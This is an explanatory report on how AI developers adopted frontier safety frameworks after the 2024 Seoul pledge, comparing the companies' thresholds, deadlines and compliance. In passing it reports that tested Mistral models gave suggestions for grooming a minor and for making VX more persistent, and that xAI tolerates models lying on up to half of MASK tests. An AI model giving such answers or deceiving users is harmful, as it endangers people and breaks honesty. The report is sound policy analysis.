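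OpenAI loosened its framework in some ways and tightened it in others. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) dropped persuasion from the framework's risks and allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirmed that the risks had really changed and announced the adjustment publicly. But OpenAI made the critical level for hacking easier to reach. In 2023 a model could qualify by exploiting unknown flaws across all software projects, whereas in 2026 OpenAI put Astra at that level because it could do so across many well-protected systems. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind was adding harmful manipulation to its framework, five months after OpenAI had removed persuasion.

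In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework again. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company had concluded the document, most of it from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify this.

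## May 2024 to February 2025: the Seoul pledge and the Paris deadline

On 21 May 2024, four days after Google DeepMind published its framework, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen AI developers had promised to have one by the next AI summit, in France. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published theirs, so only the other thirteen needed to produce new ones.

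### What the signatories promised

The pledge has a short preamble and eight numbered commitments, which AGORA reproduces in full. The central commitment required each company to set thresholds for intolerable risk and explain how it chose them. Each company also had to give specific examples of situations that would cross the thresholds and take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. According to a footnote, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold, which seems to rule out very vague thresholds.

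Each company agreed to continue developing and deploying a model only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls this a strong pre-commitment. The wording is strong, but each company sets its own threshold and decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so a company with high enough thresholds could keep the promise without ever stopping development or deployment.

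The preamble set the deadline as "the upcoming AI Summit in France" but gave no date. The summit took place on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the Midas Project treated 10 February as the due date. Companies could withhold details that would increase risk, or that would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they were still supposed to share them with trusted actors such as their home governments. The commitments cover only frontier models, those that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a company with weaker models could argue that it had to publish a document but little else.

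The pledge is voluntary, with no penalty for breaking it and no procedure for deciding whether a framework is good enough. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the summit's scientific report on AI safety, welcomed it but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that the British technology ministry, when asked when it would push for mandatory rules, replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". Four big developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let the British government test their models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had yet to do so. Rishi Sunak's government, which had obtained the new pledge, left office seven months before the pledge fell due.

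### Who signed and who did not

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* names the first sixteen signatories. Seven were the companies that had described their safety policies for the British government before Bletchley: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other nine were xAI, IBM, Cohere, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver and Samsung Electronics.

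The two governments said they had "secured" these commitments but did not explain how they chose which companies to approach. Of the nine newcomers, two came from South Korea, which co-hosted the summit, and one from France, which would host the next. Two more came from the United Arab Emirates and one each from Canada and China. Only two, IBM and xAI, were American. Officials probably started with the companies they knew and then looked for geographical spread, which they advertised in the headline. This would help explain why some signatories had models well behind the frontier.

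NVIDIA, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul pledge on 7 February 2025, the Friday before the Paris summit. MLex (2025) reported that the British government had added the four companies to its online list, and the technology ministry did not respond to questions about the change. Magic had already published its framework in July 2024, but the other three had only the weekend to publish theirs before the summit.

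DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul pledge, and neither did Apple, despite joining the White House commitments. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes that China declined to sign the Seoul Declaration, the governments' own statement at the summit. That did not prevent Chinese companies from signing the company pledge, as Zhipu did, followed by MiniMax and 01.AI. DeepSeek did sign a domestic safety pledge in December 2024, along with sixteen other Chinese companies, and the Carnegie Endowment found it strikingly similar to the international efforts. It is unclear whether anyone invited DeepSeek to sign the Seoul pledge. Few people outside China had heard of the company in May 2024, so officials may not have asked.

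### Twelve frameworks, seven of them around the deadline

| Developer | First framework | Basis for the date | Signed the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Company announcement | 21 May 2024 |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Company announcement | 21 May 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Company announcement | 21 May 2024 |
| Magic | July 2024 | Research paper from September 2024 | 7 February 2025 |
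| Naver | 2024 | Later bibliography | 21 May 2024 |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Copy of METR's list | 21 May 2024 |
| G42 | About 6 February 2025 | File's web address | 21 May 2024 |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Copy of METR's list | 21 May 2024 |
| Amazon | About 9 February 2025 | File name | 21 May 2024 |
| Cohere | By 10 February 2025 | News report from the summit | 21 May 2024 |
| xAI (draft) | By 20 February 2025 | File name | 21 May 2024 |
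| NVIDIA | By March 2025 | METR's list | 7 February 2025 |

Several of these dates are uncertain. The web address of G42's file contains what looks like a timestamp for 6 February, but that would show when someone uploaded the file, not necessarily when it became public. The bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives only the year for Naver's framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (September 2024) counted four companies with frameworks and did not include Naver, so either Naver published later that year or the count missed it.

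The clustering doesn't depend on the uncertain dates, though. Of the thirteen companies that still had to publish a framework when they signed, only Naver did so in the first eight months. Six of the remaining twelve published theirs in February 2025. Meta was the first of those six, 258 days after the signing and seven days before the summit. NVIDIA is the seventh company in the cluster, and its date is the least certain.

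### Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA

Small companies might have needed the eight months to find people who could write a framework. Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA had plenty of money and staff, so their timing is better evidence of the deadline's effect.

Microsoft had parts of a safety framework years earlier. Before the Bletchley summit, Microsoft (2023) told the British government that it ran a Deployment Safety Board jointly with OpenAI, using processes the two companies had set up in 2021. They had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release, and the board had reviewed GPT-4. But Microsoft did not disclose the thresholds. The arrangement also centred on OpenAI's models, and Microsoft referred readers to OpenAI's answer to the government for how OpenAI developed them.

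Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers the models Microsoft builds itself. Staff screen any model they expect to have frontier abilities or whose main training run uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP (about 17 times the compute of the earlier 100-billion-parameter example). They use benchmarks of general skills, such as scientific reasoning and software engineering, on the theory that a big jump in these comes before dangerous abilities. A benchmark qualifies only if the best models typically score below 70% on it, so Microsoft has to keep finding harder ones.

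If a model shows such a jump, staff test whether it can help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, or do expert work autonomously. They rate each ability low, medium, high or critical. A model rated high or critical needs safeguards that bring the rating down to medium before release. If Microsoft finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment. That promise follows the Seoul text closely, and Microsoft writes that the framework "has its genesis" in the pledge.

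Before the Bletchley summit, the British government asked Amazon for any policy, even a draft, on when it would be unsafe to continue developing or deploying a model. Amazon replied in *AI Safety Summit* (2023) that measuring frontier capabilities was "an evolving science". It said that its Titan models added no safety risk compared with internet access, and that researchers still had to agree on what a "capability" was and how it related to risk. The reply named no threshold or condition for stopping.

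Sixteen months later Amazon had three thresholds, for weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. A model crosses the cyber threshold if it would enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. Amazon promises not to deploy such a model without appropriate safeguards. It later used the framework to assess its Nova Premier model, which it judged safe to release. Amazon calls the framework consistent with its endorsement of the Seoul commitments, which is a little generous, because the pledge also covers stopping development and Amazon promises only to hold back deployment. The questions about measurement that Amazon raised in 2023 were still largely open in February 2025, so it is hard to argue that the company had been waiting for answers.

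NVIDIA is the oddest adopter because it mainly sells chips. In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) state that NVIDIA is not currently developing frontier models and explain how its existing risk process would apply if it did. Their text is a revision that took effect in August 2025. They define frontier models as those that exceed the most advanced existing models, whereas the pledge also covers models that only match them.

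NVIDIA's process gives each product a risk category from 1 to 5 according to its use, its capabilities and its autonomy. A frontier model would get a 5 and need approval from an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. Engineers then score individual hazards:

risk = likelihood × severity × observability

Each factor has a maximum of 4, so the worst possible score is 64. Hazards that are harder to detect or predict score higher on observability. In NVIDIA's example, disinformation scores 49 before safeguards and 5 after three are applied, although no combination of the permitted values multiplies to 49. This looks like a general product-safety procedure with a section on frontier AI added. The same method covers a shop's stock-monitoring camera and a model that could help build weapons, and it specifies no capability at which NVIDIA would stop.

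### Did the pledge cause these frameworks?

The pledge may have led companies to write frameworks they would not otherwise have written, or it may have affected only when they published frameworks they were going to write anyway. A deadline would bunch the publication dates together in both cases. More useful evidence is what companies had in place before they signed, and what happened among companies that had not signed.

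Frameworks were spreading before Seoul. Three of the leading developers had already published theirs, and the governments drew on those three documents when they wrote the pledge. Magic published in July 2024, about seven months before it signed. Writing a framework was also getting easier. By early 2025 a company could copy from several published examples, and Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its draft. Companies that intended to publish also had good reason to sign, so some of the pledge's apparent effect must come from which companies chose to sign.

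Magic is the only company outside the pledge known to have published a framework between Seoul and Paris. This is weak evidence that the pledge led companies to publish, because few capable developers were outside it and several of those were Chinese. IBM and Samsung are better evidence. Neither had a leading general-purpose model, yet both produced documents that METR describes as responses to the Seoul commitments. Those documents don't count as frameworks, but it is difficult to see why the companies would have written them without the pledge.

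The pledge's influence probably differed from company to company. It looks like the main cause for Amazon, which had been asked for this kind of policy in 2023 and had none to offer. It is hard to think of another reason for NVIDIA, which had no frontier models, to publish a frontier risk assessment within weeks of signing. Microsoft is the company most likely to have published eventually without the pledge, because it already had thresholds and a review board. Even so, it published its framework nearly fourteen months after OpenAI, its closest partner, and two days before the summit.

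### What happened in Paris

The summits originally had a role in checking on this work. According to RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, one aim of the series was to give leading companies a place to present and improve their frameworks. At Seoul, governments also said they would work with companies and researchers to develop proposals on risk thresholds for discussion before the French summit.

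France renamed the event the AI Action Summit and changed its emphasis. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes leaders as preferring to discuss accelerating AI and its benefits, while some side events dealt with the risks of frontier models. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reported that the summit ignored the Seoul promises entirely. The United States and Britain refused to sign the final statement. Britain, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit, complained that the statement did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance or address harder questions about national security.

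Companies therefore reported on their own compliance. OpenAI (2025) said its December 2023 framework met its commitments and promised an update later in 2025. Google DeepMind published a second version of its framework the week before the summit. The company warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, an exception that the Seoul text does not include.

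The new frameworks did come up in one discussion on the opening day, which Hersey (2025) covered for MLex in *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*. Lisa Soder, a researcher at the policy organisation Interface, complained about phrases like "we may decide" and wanted the commitments put into law. Nine months after signing the same text, the companies still disagreed about which risks it covered. Sara Hooker of Cohere said her company had concentrated on privacy, security and the effects of AI in different languages, while others had focused on "maybe more sci fi, long-term risks".

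An article in the Taipei Times (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calling ambiguous pledges a step backwards. The article argued that the summit should have turned the voluntary commitments into requirements to test new systems before release and share the results. Companies instead got another voluntary scheme. On 7 February the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, had opened a website where developers could answer a common set of questions about their safety practices under a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich democracies. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, which all already had frameworks, agreed to submit their answers by 15 April.

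## Smaller and non-US developers that published by the deadline

Four other companies that were not large US firms published frameworks by the Paris summit. They are a better test of what a company needs in order to publish one, because Microsoft and Amazon had more than enough safety staff and lawyers.

| | Naver | Magic | G42 | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | South Korea | United States | United Arab Emirates | Canada |
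| First published | 17 June 2024 | July 2024 | 6 February 2025 | 11 February 2025 |
| Form | 9 pages | Web page | Full document and web summary | 19 pages |
| Outside help named | None | None known | METR, SaferAI | Two policy institutes, as reviewers |
| SaferAI's score | 10% | 11% | 24% | 8% |
| Latest known state | Replaced in July 2026 | No new version by December 2025 | No new version by February 2026 | Still the first version in December 2026 |

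### Naver: 27 days after signing

Naver runs search, shopping, maps and payment services in South Korea, and trains the Korean-language model HyperCLOVA X. The company had plenty of money and staff, but its model was not among the world's most capable.

Naver (2024) dates its framework to 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after it signed the Seoul pledge. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Unveils AI Safety Practice Framework... Targeting Global Market with Safe AI* described it as the first of its kind in South Korea. An English version on Naver's technology blog is dated 7 August. So Naver was the fourth company to publish, just ahead of Magic, and the September 2024 count that left it out was wrong.

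Naver covers two risks. One is losing control of AI, which it defines as "severe disempowerment of the human species". The other is misuse, such as making biochemical weapons.

For loss of control, Naver sorts AI into "hyperscale", "frontier" and "future" systems. It aims to test frontier systems every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold. Google DeepMind had published the same sixfold figure exactly a month earlier, but for effective compute. Naver probably borrowed the number and misstated what it measured, because it is hard to say what six times the performance would mean. Naver suggests training compute as an indicator. Hyperscale systems, the category name Naver also uses for its own Korean model, have no testing schedule. The regular tests it planned may therefore have applied only to a kind of model it did not yet have.

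Naver assesses misuse risk by whether a system is for general or special purposes and how much it needs safety guardrails. It deploys and monitors general systems with low needs, and holds back those with high needs until it has added protections. It limits special-purpose systems with low needs to authorised users and does not release those with high needs. The board, or its risk committee, makes the final decisions. Stelling and colleagues gave Naver 90% for board oversight and 90% for how often it promises to test, though its total score was the second lowest of the twelve.

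Naver may well have signed because its own government co-hosted the summit. That is a less convincing reason for the framework, because Samsung, the other Korean signatory, produced only a document on AI that runs on its devices. Naver's announcement doesn't mention the summit or the pledge, and presents the framework as part of taking "sovereign AI" abroad, meaning models built around a particular country's language and culture. Naver also had AI principles from 2021 and an internal ethics consultation process from 2022, so it may have begun drafting before it signed. *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (Lee, 2026) reported that Naver unveiled the framework at the summit. Naver may have previewed it there, but the published text is dated June.

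Naver's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), dated 7 July, replaced the original, which the company now calls a beta. Naver had moved towards putting AI into its existing services, often by combining several models, and it rewrote the framework around those services. The new version covers how a service might affect life and physical safety, economic value, and discrimination. Naver says it built this on the misuse half of the old framework. It dropped the loss-of-control half, along with the three-month tests and the sixfold trigger. Naver had promised not to deploy systems in the highest-risk box of the old grid, but under the new grid it promises an impact assessment before launch and continued safety evaluations afterwards.

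Naver has used the new version. Lee reported that the company applied the accompanying review process to its AI Tab service. But the new version is a plan for shopping agents and search tools, and no longer for severe risks from the company's most capable models. Under the broad definition, Naver's record should therefore show an adoption on 17 June 2024 and a withdrawal on 7 July 2026.

The English copy of Naver's 2024 framework names the company's AI Safety Center as its manager, but Naver set up that centre in March 2026. So someone has edited the file since publication, though the main rules match the June 2024 announcement.

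### Magic and METR's template

Magic had a small staff but substantial funding. According to a late 2024 profile on WaytoAGI, an AI information site, it had $515 million in funding, 8,000 NVIDIA H100 chips and a "small group of engineers and researchers". These figures date from some months after Magic published its policy.

Magic's policy covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive without help, and potentially biological weapons. One danger level METR quotes is a model that would let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent. Magic called these levels illustrative and promised to develop detailed tests for them before deploying frontier coding models.

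Magic could afford this because it wouldn't have to run the full set of dangerous-capability tests until one of its models scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on problems from April to June 2024, so Magic could put off most of the expensive work until it had roughly caught up with the best coding models on sale. If the tests weren't ready when a model passed the 50% threshold, Magic would have to stop further development.

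This seems reasonable for a company behind the frontier, since a weaker model adds little danger when stronger ones already exist. But a programming score is poor evidence of what a model can do in biology. It also goes out of date quickly, since any competitive coding model would score far above 50% by 2026, yet METR had listed no new version of Magic's policy by December 2025.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a fill-in-the-blanks draft for developers behind the frontier, turns the same idea into a general method. In the first of its two stages, the company runs cheap public benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and programming, and others related to weapons, hacking and AI research, and chooses a maximum score for each. The company doesn't need more expensive tests as long as its best model scores below every maximum and hasn't been specially trained on chemical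 or biological data.

Suppose a company fills in 50% as its limit for ProtocolQA, a test on laboratory procedures. METR gives reference scores of 79% for human experts and 57.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A model that scores 40% keeps the company in the first stage if it is also below the other limits. If the next model scores 52%, the company moves into the second stage, even if the model is weak at everything else.

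The second stage is much closer to a full framework. When testing its models, the company must try as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as an attacker with the weights would. Before training its leading model further, it must write a safety case and have a third party approve it. It must halt frontier development if it can't confirm, within four weeks of starting the tests, that its security matches the model's abilities. The company repeats the tests when effective compute grows fourfold, and at least every six months.

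METR warns that simple benchmarks are only a rough guide to danger, and that the second stage may not be adequate for the most advanced developers. The first stage requires a company to publish its scores with each model release and consult an outside auditor every three to six months, which is far less work than recruiting biologists and running trials with human volunteers.

Magic's policy and this template both use LiveCodeBench, but Magic published first. METR's draft cites research from November and December 2024, months after Magic published, so if either borrowed from the other, METR borrowed from Magic.

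Magic had not signed the pledge either, so it faced no deadline. Its business plan better explains why it published a policy. Sequoia Capital, one of its investors, describes Magic's goal as automating AI research and code generation, and automated AI research is one of the dangers in the policy. A company raising money to build this has an obvious reason to explain how it would do so safely. The founders may also have believed the danger was real. There is no good evidence on who wrote the policy or why.

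### G42 and its American suppliers

G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group in which Microsoft had invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, announced its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit (G42, 2025). The announcement confirms the date in the file's web address. The Emirati newspaper The National covered the launch in *Abu Dhabi’s G42 launches AI safety framework amid global concern* (Cabral, 2025).

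G42 set thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches the biological threshold if it enables someone with only introductory experience in biology to develop a weapon, or helps design a new one that could do substantially more damage. The announcement also listed a threshold for autonomous decision-making, but G42's summary includes autonomy and manipulation only as possible later additions.

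G42 matches its protections to the risk, with four levels of deployment safeguards and four of security. At the lowest security level, it may release the weights openly. By the third, it requires encryption and controls that need more than one person to grant access. It planned to phase in these measures over more than a year. A board of four named executives oversees the framework, and G42 promised annual outside reviews and a transparency report.

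METR and SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. SaferAI later ranked it third of the twelve, above those of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. G42's lead over these larger companies came mostly from governance, where it scored 38% and Google DeepMind 12%. SaferAI disclosed its part in writing the framework and published its reasoning for each mark, but the ranking still deserves slightly less weight, because advisers who know what a good framework should contain will tend to produce one that does well on their own criteria. Even so, the result suggests that a company can get much of the expertise it lacks from outside advisers.

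Beyond the pledge, G42's most likely motive was access to American chips. The United States controlled exports of advanced AI chips to the Emirates, and in January 2025 it announced a stricter worldwide licensing system. American officials worried that chips or models might leak to rivals, especially China. A customer that promises encryption, outside audits and protection against theft should be easier to approve. G42's announcement names the American companies Microsoft, NVIDIA, AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm as partners.

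This is circumstantial, because G42 cited only the Seoul and Bletchley agreements. Being Emirati can't be the whole explanation, since the Technology Innovation Institute, also in Abu Dhabi, signed the same pledge and had published nothing by December 2025. G42's particular dependence on American partners is a better explanation. In May 2025 it joined OpenAI, Oracle, NVIDIA, SoftBank and Cisco in launching Stargate UAE, a huge data centre project, but there is no evidence that the framework helped it join.

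When it published the framework, G42 put part of it into practice by launching the X-Risks Leaderboard, which measures models' risks in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Later progress is hard to trace. In February 2026, when the final phase of the plan was due to start, G42's summary page was unchanged and still described the rollout in the future tense.

### Cohere and its business customers

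Cohere, based in Toronto, sells language models to companies and governments. Digital Watch's *Cohere secures $500m funding to expand secure enterprise AI* reported a valuation of $6.8 billion some months after Cohere published its framework.

Cohere's announcement is dated 11 February 2025, the second and last day of the summit. The news report from the opening day suggests the document may already have been public. Judging only by the announcement date, Cohere was on time if the deadline was the end of the summit, but a day late if it was the start.

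Cohere (2025) made compliance easy by rejecting much of what the pledge asked for. The company argues that the methods used to study catastrophic risk are immature. For example, it says research on biological weapons looks at access to information, ignores the other steps an attacker would need to take, and doesn't systematically compare models with the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". In its table of harms, it rates discrimination in summarising job applications as high in both likelihood and severity. It rates malware as severe but unlikely, because its customers usually control what their staff can do.

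The objection to the research was fair in early 2025, but declining to set any thresholds for severe risks is still an odd response to a pledge to set them.

Cohere has what it calls a bright line. It considers a new model safe to launch if tests show no significant regressions from earlier versions, such as more biased answers or weaker resistance to attack. This rule can catch a careless update, but it is badly suited to growing capabilities. A new model could be much better at designing a pathogen and still pass every test on Cohere's list, because none of the results got worse. The rule adds little work, since a company selling to banks would run most of these tests anyway.

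Researchers at two policy organisations, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, reviewed Cohere's framework. Cohere's chief scientist has the final say on releases. Cohere can't see how customers use models that they run on their own machines, so it leaves monitoring to those customers.

Cohere had a commercial motive for publishing its framework, and its customers' needs explain the content. Cohere says its customers expect high standards of security and privacy, and Carahsoft, a supplier to government agencies, offers the framework to public-sector buyers as a Cohere white paper. In June 2025 Cohere (2025) pointed to the framework when announcing a partnership to reach defence and intelligence agencies. But Cohere already had an AI security guide and an enterprise safety guide for its customers, who didn't need another document during the Paris summit, so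 the pledge better explains the timing.

Cohere promised to update the framework as practices developed. In December 2026 its website still presented the first version.

### How much capacity publication took

Writing a framework takes little work. Naver's was nine pages long and relied on an existing board committee, and G42 had independent expert groups to call on. A few knowledgeable people could probably produce any of these documents within weeks. None of the four developers was poor, however, so their examples don't show whether one with ten staff and no investors could have done the same.

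Developers with more resources did not reliably publish better frameworks. On SaferAI's scale, Naver scored one point below Magic, a start-up with a fraction of Naver's staff, and G42 scored six points above both Microsoft and Amazon.

Most of the expense of a framework comes from carrying it out, because quarterly tests, annual audits and strong security need specialists year after year. These companies mostly put that off. Magic tied its tests to a benchmark score, Naver left hyperscale models out of its schedule, and G42 spread its work over more than a year. Cohere left out the risks that would have been most expensive to test. SaferAI gave both Magic and Naver zero for commitments to share test results, so outsiders were unlikely to learn whether either company had built the capacity it would eventually need.

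## 2025 and 2026: signatories that published late or not at all

Six signatories outside China had no finished framework for their most capable models by the Paris summit, not counting NVIDIA, which had only just signed. Of the six, only xAI and Mistral were still training models anywhere near the frontier, so their records are more useful for judging the pledge than those of the other four.

| Signatory | Training frontier models in February 2025? | What it published | Latest known position |
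|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Draft in February 2025, final version in August 2025 | New version in June 2026 |
| Mistral | Large models, somewhat behind the leaders | Nothing | Still nothing known in December 2026 |
| Inflection | No | Nothing | Nothing by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Smaller models only | Nothing | Nothing by December 2025 |
| IBM | Smaller models only | Summary of its AI governance | No framework by December 2025 |
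| Samsung | Mainly models for its own products | Framework for on-device AI | No broader framework by December 2025 |

### xAI: a draft, then three more versions

xAI met the deadline with a draft. The file from xAI (2025) has 10 February, the first day of the summit, in its name. A second copy from xAI (2025) has 20 February in its name and opens with the same text. METR's March 2025 review linked to the later copy, which may be why the later date is better known. If the earlier file name is right, xAI's adoption under the broad definition dates from 10 February, and it was on time.

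However, xAI expected to use the draft only for "future models not currently in development". This wording excluded every model the company had, including Grok 3, its strongest at the time, which it released on 17 February. The Seoul pledge makes no exception for models that a company is already building.

xAI also promised an updated version within three months. That meant 10 May according to the first copy and 20 May according to the second, which repeated the promise unchanged. The company missed both dates, released Grok 4 in July, and published its final version on 20 August, at least three months late. By then it had agreed to follow the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models had begun that month. The law may have done more than the lapsed promise to get the document finished.

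xAI's final version (2025) covers malicious use and loss of control. It defines a catastrophe fairly cautiously, as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

xAI also set numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also lie in fewer than half of the tests on MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to say things they don't believe. Numbers like these are easier to check than phrases such as "as appropriate". But the second is lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Both also measure how a model behaves, so, like Cohere's bright line, they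 could miss a big jump in what it is able to do.

In February 2025 the Midas Project named xAI among the companies that had not fulfilled every part of the pledge. In the opening pages of its August text, xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". Stelling and colleagues criticised this kind of vague wording across the twelve frameworks.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for its framework. Its reviewers found some useful threat modelling (analysis of how an attack might unfold), but only for chemical and biological weapons, where xAI lists five steps on which its models must not give substantial help. They also found that xAI had not said who decides on releases and had no advisory, audit or oversight body, which they said made the thresholds "effectively non-binding". METR credits xAI with a condition for halting deployment. The two judgements are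 compatible, because METR recorded whether xAI had made a promise and the reviewers asked who would enforce it.

Some of the institute's criticism may have been out of date. It collected evidence until June 2026 but gave its reviewers the August 2025 text, which xAI had replaced on 30 December. The replacement from xAI (2025) is renamed the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, and the company says that it complies with California's frontier AI law. It sorts what xAI tests for into three groups: how easily users can abuse a model, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and skills with both good and bad uses, such as hacking. xAI says it looks at separate behaviours because each one affects some dangers more than others. For example, better hacking makes a rogue AI more likely but has little effect on the risk of bioterrorism.

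The day before that update, xAI had sued California over a different law, which requires developers to disclose their training data. The company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI still opposed some disclosure, and probably thought that a safety framework revealed much less of commercial value than a list of its data.

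Another version from xAI (2026) took effect on 30 June 2026 and uses terms from the EU Code. In the passage on outside standards, xAI no longer mentions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose best practices it had cited in December. This was at least the company's fourth text in under 18 months, and it seems to have written the last two with legislation in mind.

### Mistral: still no published framework

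Of the signatories, Mistral most clearly broke its promise to publish a framework. It signed at Seoul, the deadline was a summit in Paris, where it is based, and it was still training large general-purpose models. Its biggest language model at the time, Mistral Large 2, had 123 billion parameters. The best American models were somewhat stronger, but Mistral was still obliged to publish.

Mistral had still not published a framework in July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute told it to "publish a full safety framework and governance structure". The institute ranked Mistral last of nine developers, with a score of 0.33 out of 4.3. Mistral had not submitted answers to the institute's survey or to the G7 questionnaire on safety practices. No published framework had surfaced by early December 2026. Because Mistral has signed the EU Code, officials may have seen an unpublished framework, but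 that would not count as adoption.

In May 2025, Euronews reported that an American AI security company had tested two Mistral models (Davies, 2025). The models gave detailed suggestions for persuading a minor to meet for sex and for changing the nerve agent VX so that it would last longer in the environment. A security company has a commercial interest in alarming results, and a chatbot's answer about VX doesn't prove that the answer would help anyone make or use it. Still, readers would have learned from a public framework how serious Mistral considered such a failure and what it planned to do about it.

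The question became more pressing as the models improved. On 6 October 2026 Mistral launched a preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on 3,800 NVIDIA chips in its own data centres. The model solved 93% of Cybench, a set of 40 exercises from hacking competitions. It also scored 82% on a test of reproducing real software flaws and then patching them, the highest of any model. That ranking slightly overstates its relative ability, because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse the task and score near zero.

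OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon have all written thresholds for cyberattacks, among other risks. Without a threshold from Mistral, outsiders can't tell whether the company thinks its model is close to a dangerous level, or whether it has such a level in mind.

Mistral did test the model before releasing the weights. Cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities got a version with looser moderation and stronger hacking abilities, and spent the rest of the month looking for problems. A good framework would call for similar testing. But Mistral had announced on the first day that it would release the weights by the end of October, and it had no public rule on which findings would lead it to withhold the weights.

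Mistral released the weights that month as planned. It reported that the model refused 96.6% of malicious hacking requests on average, slightly more than the preview and more than any other open model Mistral had measured. This is a good result for the model as supplied, but people who have the weights may be able to remove the refusals.

The day after OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on safety grounds, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told CNBC that the American debate about frontier risk was "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" (Constantin, 2026, *'A cover for the negligence'*). He also called the American lead "not extremely large", and CNBC reported that Mistral had no plans to slow down.

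Mensch told CNBC that agents with many tools can do things nobody expects, that companies need systems to contain them, and that Mistral gives its customers ways to monitor them. He seems to think the controls belong in the systems around a model. This makes sense for a bank that wants to control its own agents, but it offers no protection against a criminal who downloads the model and runs it without those systems. The Future of Life Institute, however, finds that Mistral's leaders consistently downplay frontier risk and sometimes dismiss it.

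Mistral does not seem to have explained why it hasn't published a framework, but its record looks much more like a choice than an oversight. Lack of money would be a poor excuse, because the company was worth €6 billion in May 2025, according to Davies, and Naver had met the pledge with a nine-page document.

### Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute

Inflection had lost most of its ability to build frontier models before it signed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, including two co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and reportedly paid about $650 million, largely for a licence to Inflection's models. When Inflection signed at Seoul two months later, it was moving from Pi, its consumer chatbot, to software for businesses. In November 2024 its new chief executive, Sean White, said it would no longer compete to build the next generation of models.

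A non-adopter's record ends when it stops developing its own models, so Inflection should leave the risk set in about November 2024, three months before the deadline. The exact month is debatable because a company can keep adapting old models after it stops competing. METR was right to list Inflection as unpublished in December 2025, but counting it as a company that resisted publishing would be misleading, because the people who had built its models were by then at Microsoft, which did publish a framework.

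The Technology Innovation Institute, which the government of Abu Dhabi funds, was still training models when the deadline passed, but they were no longer among the largest. In September 2023 it had released Falcon 180B, which had 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about

6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The main training run for Falcon 3, released in December 2024, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 14 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a sixth of the earlier figure. By then, the leading developers were using far more compute than before.

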